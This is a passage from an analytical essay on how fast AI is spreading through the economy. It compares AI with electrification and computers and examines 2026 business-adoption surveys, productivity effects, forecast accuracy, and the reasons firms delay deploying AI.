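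Devine's shares for electric motors, 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929, are enough to fit this curve if the ceiling is 100 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives κ(t − t₀) = ln(d/(D − d)), which is −1.099 in 1909 and 1.266 in 1929. That is a rise of 2.365 in 20 years, so κ is about 0.118 a year, and going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.4/0.118, or about 37 years. The midpoint falls in 1918, which is consistent with the share of just over half that David and Wright give for 1919.

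A forecast based on early figures would have been much less accurate. Motors went from less than 0.5 per cent of factory power in 1889 to about 5 per cent in 1899, which implies that κ was at least 0.23. A curve fitted in 1899 would have had motors reaching 90 per cent by 1921 at the latest, whereas the fit to the later figures gives about 1937. Forecasts for AI based on its first few years of use have the same weakness.

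The ceiling is also a guess until adoption levels off. If the ceiling for motors had been 80 per cent, the shares for 1909 and 1929 would imply that the same climb took only 20 years. Here the 1919 figure rules that out, because a curve with that ceiling would already have reached about 65 per cent by then. For a technology that is still spreading, there may be no later figure to check against.

Another limitation of the logistic curve is that it describes how many people or firms have adopted a technology, not how heavily they use it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the measure also includes the amount of use. The headline figure for American doctors' use of AI also leaves out how heavily they use it.

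### Lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated adoption lags in 166 countries for 15 technologies, ranging from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. The data covered 1820 to 2003.

In their study, an adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. They inferred the adoption date from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use tends to grow fastest just after a country starts, so if growth is slowing sharply, the country probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, they counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788. They estimated that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, giving lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years.

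The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. (The version published in 2010 gives an average of 45.) Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries did, so an average across all the technologies is a poor estimate of the lag for any one of them.

Newer technologies spread much faster. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. A technology's average adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for every decade later it appeared. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started long before computers.

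This trend probably exaggerates how quickly recent technologies spread, because the data end in 2003. A technology from 1983 could not show a lag of more than 20 years, whereas railways had almost two centuries to reach the slowest countries. Comin and Hobijn also acknowledge that the trend can't continue in a straight line. Starting from 15 years for the personal computer, the lag would reach zero for technologies invented about 35 years later.

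The estimates are also less reliable than the averages suggest. Comin and Hobijn had enough data to make estimates for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but only 836 of the estimates were plausible and precise. Most of the rest implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention.

These lags end when a country starts using a technology, which is closer to first deployment than to diffusion. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that rich and poor countries have become more alike in when they adopt new technologies, but less alike in how widely they end up using them. Earlier adoption therefore does not guarantee earlier heavy use. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the analysis to 31 technologies, including newer digital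 and sustainable-energy ones. It gives an average lag of 41 years and finds that developing economies use the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989, even though businesses had spent heavily on computers.

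David sorted the explanations into three kinds. The statistics might be wrong, computers might be less useful than enthusiasts thought, or the benefits might be real but slow to arrive. He preferred the last but thought all three were partly true.

Faulty statistics could not explain most of the slowdown. An official commission had found that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make growth look too low. David corrected productivity growth by that much and assumed that the error began only in 1966, which favours the measurement explanation. Growth still fell by about 0.3 points a year. The shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, accounted for only about 12 per cent of the slowdown in output per hour.

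The evidence gave more support to the argument that computers had been oversold. Computers were still a small part of the economy's capital, and the economist Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. Many companies also used their new personal computers as little more than terminals for an existing mainframe. David compared this to group drive, in which factories added motors but kept much of the old machinery for transmitting power.

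He also compared how far the two technologies had spread. Computers provided about 0.6 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14 per cent by 1990. Computers in the late 1980s had therefore spread roughly as far as electric motors had at the start of the century, two decades before the productivity surge, so on this view Solow was looking for the gains too early.

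Productivity growth then picked up, about 26 years after the first microprocessor. Output per hour rose by 0.8 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996, but growth was back to around 2 per cent by the end of the decade. David had been right that it was too soon to give up on computers. But he warned against using electrification to predict dates, and the computer boom did not last as long. According to David and Wright, the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. By contrast, the economist Chad Syverson (2022), in a talk on *The Productivity J-Curve*, reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2 per cent a year from 2005 to 2021.

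### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can temporarily lower measured productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute this to the cost of reorganisation. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but when the firm spends the same money on retraining staff or redesigning work, they mostly record only the cost, even though the firm will benefit for years.

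Suppose a company with 100 employees makes $10 million of goods a year and wants its customers to order online:

1. For two years, ten employees stop making goods. They redesign the ordering process and teach customers to use it. Output falls to $9 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent.
2. In fact those ten employees are producing something worth about $1 million a year, the new way of working. If statisticians counted it as output, productivity would not have changed.
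3. The ten employees go back to making goods. Thanks to the new process, the company now makes $10.3 million of goods with the same staff and equipment, and measured productivity is 3 per cent higher than at the start.
4. This figure is too flattering, because the company is also using a $2 million asset that appears nowhere in its recorded capital. Part of the apparent gain in efficiency is really the return on that asset.

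On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true level and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. The same thing happens to the economy's growth rate when many firms reorganise at once. For one type of capital, such as computers, the error is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

The ratio λ/z is the total value a firm creates for each dollar of recorded investment, so λ/z − 1 is the unrecorded part. zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock.

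For example, suppose that every recorded dollar of investment comes with two unrecorded ones, so λ/z is 3, and that recorded investment is 2 per cent of output. If investment initially grew by 30 per cent a year and the capital stock by 15 per cent, official figures would understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.15), or 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slowed to 5 per cent and the stock's to 10 per cent, official figures would overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points. Once both grew at the same rate, the error would disappear.

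Assets that nobody records are hard to value, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the stock market to estimate their worth. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its unrecorded ones. Across American companies, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly $1.90 to $3.00 of market value, depending on the method. Applying the same approach to computer hardware and software, they estimated in the version of their paper published in 2021 that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level.

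These estimates are much stronger evidence for the dip than for the later rise. The gap was 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004, according to the abstract of the revised working paper, and it was wider 13 years later, although the theory predicts that official figures will eventually catch up and overshoot. Firms may still have been investing heavily in new software. But market value is also an imperfect measure of hidden assets. The model assumes competitive firms and accurate share prices, and market value also rises when a company has a monopoly or investors are too optimistic.

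In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could already explain the slow growth of the 2010s. That explanation would have required about $107 billion of unrecorded investment a year, 2.7 to 4.1 times companies' recorded AI spending in 2016. The researchers thought that ratio was possible for 2017 but that AI had been too small to matter much in earlier years.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because such figures are expected both in the early years of a very important technology and from one that does little. To tell the two apart, economists would need independent evidence that firms are building assets that will pay off.

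### Why the past is a limited guide to AI

All these studies rely on a small number of technologies that had already succeeded when researchers chose them. The studies therefore show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how likely AI is to do the same. Their estimates of timing could be biased in either direction. Leaving out failures makes adoption look faster, but concentrating on technologies that required new factories or railway lines probably makes it look slower than it is for products that people can start using right away.

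The length of a lag also depends on when one starts counting. Electric motors took about 38 years from the opening of Edison's generating stations in 1881 to provide half of factory power. But David says the main components of a universal electricity supply were not in place until about 1902 or 1903, and counting from then, it took only about 16 years. For AI, one could likewise start from the first neural networks in the 1950s, the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or whenever AI agents became reliable enough for the job in question. Applying a 40-year lag to these starting points would give dates that span about 70 years.

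Prices are another difference. The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison because computers were getting cheaper so much faster than electricity had. David replied that the real price of computer services had fallen by about 8 per cent a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, close to the 7 per cent a year for electricity in the first half of the century. That reply would not work for AI if the price of a given benchmark score is falling 13-fold (92 per cent) a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate. But David also argued that the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything around the technology. That argument still applies, and the experience of the factories supports it, since power was such a small part of their costs.

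None of these technologies could help install itself. People had to draw up new factory floor plans to suit electric motors, and in 1987 they still had to work out how a company should reorganise its ordering department around computers and train the staff. Much of the delay was the time this work took. AI can already do some of it, so its lags could be shorter, but these studies can't show whether they will be.

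## How much AI is used now, and what it has changed

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 include about a quarter, a little over half and nearly nine in ten. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent estimates differ more than tenfold. They differ mostly because researchers asked different people and counted different things as use.

The US Census Bureau has the largest sample. The programmer Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a pool of 1.2 million. Ramp, which runs a spending platform for companies, looks at payments. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people at all levels of organisations around the world, and published its latest results in August in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff,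 Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) used telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses. The ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, runs a separate survey. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to reach senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

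| Data | Who | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Representative sample of US businesses, to early May 2026 | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 19.8% |
| UK government | 3,503 UK businesses, January to April 2026 | Use of at least one AI technology | 32% |
| UK statistics agency | UK businesses with ten or more employees, June 2026 | Use of at least one AI technology | About 35% |
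| Ramp | More than 85,000 US businesses in its payment data, September 2026 | Any payment for an AI product or service that month | 55.9% |
| Central banks' survey | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May and June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% |

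The Census and Ramp figures come from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), and the British government's result comes from *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The Census figure has risen since May. By early October, 23 per cent of American firms with one to four employees were using AI, and the national rate was probably close to that because most firms are small.

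### A change of wording that nearly doubled the figure

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the last two weeks. On 17 November, it began asking about "any of its business functions". A plumber who drafted invoices with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The share of firms answering yes rose from about 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Some firms may have just started using AI, but the new wording must account for most of the increase.

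Joining the two series would therefore show a boom that didn't happen. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes in September 2025 and about 30 per cent in February 2026. The question has stayed the same since then, so the rise to 41 per cent by early October is real.

The old series misled people in the other direction. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data under a title saying that adoption was falling at large companies. The chart showed that their adoption rate had dropped from about 14 per cent in July to 12 per cent in August. Willison updated the chart a year later and found steady growth in every size group under the new question.

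There may soon be a second break. Because of an executive order, the Bureau began asking businesses on 19 October 2026 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. Some owners may not think of the chatbot that writes their emails as super intelligence, so measured use could fall even if actual use does not.

### Why the other figures differ

Size explains part of the range. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one business each, and in October only 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI. By contrast, 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. But size is not enough. If every firm in America used AI as often as those with 250 or more employees, the Census figure would still be only 41 per cent, less than half of McKinsey's. (Billion-dollar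 companies are mostly larger than that, so size may matter somewhat more than this comparison suggests.)

A bank with 50,000 employees counts as using AI under McKinsey's definition if one marketing team regularly writes advertisements with it. By that definition, 89 per cent of the organisations surveyed use AI. Only 44 per cent of those said they were scaling it across the enterprise, rather than experimenting or running pilots. That is about 39 per cent of the whole sample, which is a better indication of how many companies have changed how they work.

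The choice of respondents can make an even larger difference. Two recent surveys measured how many small British businesses use AI "regularly". Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports that the accounting software company Intuit put the figure at 88 per cent. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* describes a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses that put it at 21 per cent, and only 6 per cent had built AI into daily work across the business. Both surveys covered Britain and used the word "regularly", so they must have reached very different businesses. Intuit's respondents may well be more comfortable with software than the average small business owner.

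Ramp's customers are also probably quicker than most companies to buy AI, since they already manage their spending on a modern platform. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as more than half of "all businesses", which is wrong unless Ramp's customers are typical. As the St. Louis Fed acknowledges, the payment data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software, which pushes the estimate down.

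Representative surveys are the best guide for forecasting how AI use will spread. The two official British surveys agree fairly well. The government's telephone survey found that 32 per cent of businesses use AI, and the statistics agency found that 28 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten employees do, as do about 35 per cent of those with ten or more. Roughly a quarter of American firms and three in ten British firms use AI for at least one purpose. Among large firms, the share is between 40 and 52 per cent, depending on the country and the survey.

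Use is growing quickly on these measures too. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, the British government's survey, put the figure at 16 per cent in its first round, for which interviewers called businesses in early 2025. The statistics agency's figure for firms with ten or more employees was about 12 per cent in September 2023. If adoption among those firms follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the rise from 12 to 35 per cent in 2.7 years implies that κ, the speed of adoption, is about 0.5 a year. Adoption would then take about nine years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with 37 for electric motors in American factories.

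That comparison makes AI use look more extensive than it is. The figures for motors are shares of all the power that factories used, so they measure how much work the motors did, whereas the British figures measure only how many firms use any AI.

### How heavily people use it

A fairer comparison would use AI's share of work. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By this rough measure, AI had spread about as far as electricity had in 1899, when electric motors provided about 5 per cent of factory power. AI reached this level three years after the release of ChatGPT, while motors took 18 years from the opening of Edison's generating stations.

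*Firm Data on AI* found a similar level of use. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged 1.5 hours, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. These were mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers, and their junior staff may use AI more or less than they do.

Most firms use AI for a narrow range of work. Among American firms using generative AI, 85 per cent named writing or editing documents and email as one of their biggest uses, 45 per cent named summarising documents and 13 per cent named coding. British firms that have adopted AI use an average of only 1.6 kinds of AI tool, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*. In the British government's survey, 14 per cent of businesses considered AI highly or critically important to their operations.

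Few firms that use AI have reorganised around it. In response to extra Census questions asked between November 2025 and February 2026, 64 per cent of the firms using AI said they had changed nothing about the business to do so. Another 15 per cent had built new workflows, and just over 1 per cent had hired someone with AI skills. If most adopters haven't reorganised, they can't have much of the hidden investment that, according to the productivity J-curve, pays off later.

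Large companies are ahead of smaller ones in adopting AI agents, which carry out several steps of a job by themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 40 per cent of respondents from billion-dollar organisations said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

### Effects on jobs and productivity

More than 90 per cent of the executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 per cent said it had not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee.

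The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months.

| Period of the survey | Employment rose | Employment fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Small and large firms gave similar answers, and Tabarrok reports that weighting the answers by number of employees gives essentially the same result. The share of firms reporting any change fell slightly while adoption rose, possibly in part because the broader question brought in firms that use AI only lightly.

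In the second round, 10 per cent of the firms using AI said that it performed a task an employee used to do, while 44 per cent said that it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work. About a fifth of American firms used AI, so it had taken over some employee's task at about 2 per cent of all firms. Of that 2 per cent, 7.1 per cent (roughly one in 700 of all American firms) said AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks, up from 2.4 per cent two years earlier.

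These answers come from a very large sample, but they would miss some kinds of job loss. A manager who would otherwise have hired two graduates might truthfully report no change. A translation agency that closed because its customers switched to chatbots would not be in the survey. The last round also ended in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the months since then, when agents were spreading fastest at large companies.

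Other surveys seem to contradict the executives on productivity. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. Half of the adopters in the British government's survey reported a modest overall gain. But only 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of those earnings to AI and called its impact significant.

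All of this could be true at once. An employee who finishes a report an hour early is more productive by her own account, but sales per employee don't change unless she uses that hour for something valuable. The total time saved is still small, too. If AI helps with 5.7 per cent of work tasks and cuts the time for each by a quarter, it would save about 1.4 per cent of working time. Output per hour would rise by about the same percentage if people filled all of that time with equally useful work. Few executives would notice a gain of that size over three years, and those who did might credit something else.

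Official productivity statistics can't settle the question either. A gain of 1.4 per cent spread over three years adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Growth in output per hour often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, such as recessions or shifts between industries. One year's growth, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is raising productivity. The pickup of the late 1990s was easier to see because growth rose by more than a percentage point and stayed higher for several years.

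Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. That would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American executives expect a larger productivity gain, of 2.25 per cent. Employees in the United States, who answered the same questions, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

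Businesses have recently overestimated how likely AI was to shrink their workforces, although executives should know their own plans better than their staff do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a decline, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39 per cent.

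### Forecasts that have already come due

McKinsey's respondents expected too much change, but most people who forecast AI capabilities in 2025 expected too little. Most of the results below come from Todd, who compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

| Stage | Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrival | Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
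| Capability arrival | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability arrival | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Deployment | Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
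| Diffusion | Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Economic impact | Organisations where AI reduces the workforce within a year | 32% (McKinsey's respondents) | 14% |
| Economic impact | Large effects on GDP or employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. The task lengths in the third row are METR's measurements of how long a skilled person would need to do each task.

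The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

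But his claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI is a little too strong, because forecasters disagreed a good deal about capabilities and some of them were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers another group, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good. They expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a year before Todd expected 32, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 too low on a test of simple computer use.

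The errors were smaller at the later stages. The best FrontierMath score was already almost three times Todd's forecast months before the target date. Use at work was about 1.4 times the typical forecast, and the share of organisations reporting job cuts was less than half of what McKinsey's respondents had expected. The comparison is loose, because different people made these forecasts over different periods. But it suggests that when AI improves faster than expected, forecasters should not bring forward every later date by the same amount. In 2025, doing so would have made a forecast of job losses less accurate.

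### What AI companies' revenue shows about deployment

Revenue is the strongest sign that deployment is also running ahead of expectations. It beat even the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes an unusually rapid takeoff. Its writers had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. (Todd's own forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.)

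Customers who keep paying for AI products presumably find them useful, so revenue is better evidence of usefulness than survey answers, which people can give without spending anything. Revenue may also understate how fast use is growing. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a customer whose bill stays the same can do far more with AI each year, although many customers spend the savings on better models.

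Revenue doesn't show how widely AI has spread. A hundred thousand firms spending $1 million each and ten million firms spending $10,000 each would both produce $100 billion in revenue. Some of the money comes from consumers, and some pays for subscriptions that employees hardly use. About a fifth of McKinsey's survey respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, so part of the revenue comes from heavy users who are already trying to spend less.

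Some spending on AI replaces other spending. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If a company cancels a $50,000 software licence and spends $20,000 on AI to build a replacement, AI revenue goes up by $20,000, but the company's sales may not change.

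Finally, $100 billion is enormous revenue for two companies but small relative to the US economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year. It would be about 0.3 per cent of that output even if American customers paid all of it. To raise output by 1 per cent, those customers would have to produce about three dollars of extra goods and services for every dollar they spent on AI. Some probably do, but most firms still use AI mainly to help with documents and email.

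## Why firms are slow to use AI that is already available

Firms make little use of AI even though the best models can solve famous problems in mathematics. This may be because organisations are slow to change, and AI could already do much more than they use it for. Or AI may still lack something most jobs require, in which case firms are right not to rely on it.

The two explanations imply different dates for when AI becomes capable of the work. Suppose that by 2035 half of all insurers let AI settle ordinary claims from start to finish. The deployment lag is nine years if 2026 models could already do this, but two years if no model can until 2033. In either case, use would be low in 2026.

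### Obstacles inside the organisation

In *The Deployment Wall*, Costa (2026) blames organisations for slow adoption. He divides an AI project into six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's systems, arranging monitoring and accountability, redesigning the work, getting staff to use the result and making money from it.

Choosing the model is usually the quickest part of adopting AI. Connecting it to a company's data is harder, because the data may be spread across a dozen systems with conflicting records. An assistant that can read everything must also apply each user's permissions, so that a payroll manager can ask about salaries but a receptionist can't. Costa cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the usual way for a company to check who a user is.

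Moderate losses at each stage compound. If 60 per cent of the projects that reach each of the six stages get through it, about 5 per cent (0.6⁶) get through all six. The 60 per cent is only an illustration, as are Costa's rates, but the result is close to a finding from MIT's Project NANDA, which reported in 2025 that about 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit.

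The match is weak evidence for the organisational explanation, because obstacles of any kind could produce it. If staff abandon a tool because it keeps making the same mistake, the project fails at the adoption stage, but the cause is the model. The NANDA report named the systems' failure to learn as the main barrier, since most of them did not retain feedback or adapt to their context. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, cites the same report to argue that model quality is not the problem.

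He also acknowledges that small organisations with simple data face fewer of these obstacles. Yet the largest organisations are ahead of smaller ones in adopting AI agents. This may be because they gain more from each system they connect, but organisational complexity can't be the only thing slowing adoption.

The time spent checking AI's work fits both explanations. Say a report takes an employee an hour to write. AI drafts it almost instantly, but she needs 20 minutes to check the draft, and 30 per cent of the time she has to write the report herself anyway. On average she saves 60 − 20 − 18, or 22 minutes. A model that failed only 10 per cent of the time would save her 34 minutes. Even a perfect model would save only 40 minutes until her employer let her send out drafts she hadn't checked.

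### Gains measured in real workplaces

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them, at different times, an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The less experienced agents gained the most, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

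The researchers found signs that the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits, which it could learn because the company had a written record of its support conversations. Few jobs leave such a complete record of how people do them.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed about 12 per cent more tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster. On another task, which the researchers had chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Employers who can't tell in advance which tasks suit the model have a good reason to keep checking its work.

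Both studies tested AI that is now several generations old, so today's gains could be much larger. But the studies show that firms could benefit from AI without waiting for a better model.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83 per cent of workers had used them, compared with 47 per cent elsewhere. Both groups had access to much the same models, so encouragement probably made a real difference, although the employers with the most to gain from chatbots may also have been the most likely to encourage their use.

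Encouragement got people to use the chatbots of 2024, but users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time, and the records ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent.

### Why a firm might wait for a better model

A firm may also put off an AI project that would pay for itself, because a later version could pay much better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) treats the ability to wait as a real option. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later. A firm that hasn't yet paid for an AI system has a similar right, which it gives up by installing one now.

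Suppose an insurer can spend $2 million, which it can't recover, on a system for handling claims. With today's models the system would save $1 million a year for two years. There is an even chance that models will be no better next year, and an even chance that a system installed then would save $4 million in that year. The insurer has three choices:

- It can deploy now. Because it would design the system around today's model, it would capture only 20 per cent of any later improvement.
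- It can wait a year and install the system only if models have improved.
- It can run a pilot for $0.2 million. The pilot saves nothing this year, but staff learn to prepare the data and check the results, so a system installed next year would save 25 per cent more.

| Choice | Models don't improve | Models improve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1 + 1 − 2 = $0 | 1 + 1.6 − 2 = $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
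| Wait | $0 | 4 − 2 = $2 million | $1.0 million |
| Pilot | −$0.2 million | 5 − 2 − 0.2 = $2.8 million | $1.3 million |

Deploying now is profitable, but it is the worst of the three choices. A survey would show an insurer that had AI good enough to pay for itself but was not using it, even though its managers had made no mistake.

Faster progress strengthens the case for delay, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. If the better models saved $6 million instead of $4 million, deploying now would be worth $0.5 million, waiting $2 million and the pilot $2.55 million. Uncertainty also favours delay. If the insurer knew that next year's system would save $2.5 million, the average of $1 million and $4 million, waiting would be worth only $0.5 million. Deploying now would be worth $0.3 million either way.

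In general, the values of the three choices are:

Deploy = Akm₀ − I + δA(k + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

Wait = δE[max(AkM − I, 0)]

Pilot = −p + δE[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

Here m₀ is the quality of today's AI, M is next year's quality, which the firm doesn't yet know, and μ is the average it expects. The firm's skill in using AI is k, which grows by d if it deploys and by ℓ if it runs a pilot. The scale of the work is A, the cost of installation is I, the cost of the pilot is p, and δ is the discount on next year's money. E means the average over possible outcomes. The "max" terms appear because a firm that has not yet committed can still decide against the system.

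Whether a firm should deploy now often depends on ρ, the share of later progress that an installed system captures. In the example, deploying now beats the pilot only if ρ is above about 87 per cent, which would require a system that lets the insurer swap in new models easily. Tewari's equations leave out the option of replacing the system later. If the insurer could deploy now and pay another $2 million for a new system next year, deploying now would be worth $0.5 million, still less than waiting.

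This could explain why many firms use AI while few have reorganised around it. A chatbot subscription is cheap and easy to cancel, so firms have little reason to wait, whereas a redesigned claims department is expensive to undo. There is little evidence that firms reason this way, though. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, presents his numbers only as illustrations. He cites a study by Gandhi and colleagues, in which companies whose staff were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. But those companies might have cut investment because they expected AI to reduce demand for what they sell.

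### Would an AI that learned on the job spread quickly?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects all of these explanations. He writes that "economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities," where "cope" means a comforting excuse.

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. Hiring is slow and risky, since employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive, yet companies do it all the time. An AI that matched a human employee would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and an employer who had vetted one copy could trust the next. Companies would therefore adopt such an AI faster than they hire people. They aren't adopting today's AI that quickly, so Patel concludes that it doesn't match a human employee. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who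 points out that skilled immigrants join the economy without waiting decades for firms to reorganise.

Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody has to set up a training programme for each small task when they employ a person. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and next week she will have a different problem.

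Patel reached this view partly through his own work. In an earlier essay (Patel 2025), he said he had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for producing his podcast. He concluded that it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models, and that managers at large companies are not simply too old-fashioned to use them. He also points out that AI companies pay to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel, which would be largely pointless if they expected models to soon learn those skills on the job.

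Patel's other evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. The gap had narrowed by July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year, about 1/300 of $30 trillion. Most organisations can't have changed much in seven months, so better models probably account for a good deal of the growth, as Patel would expect.

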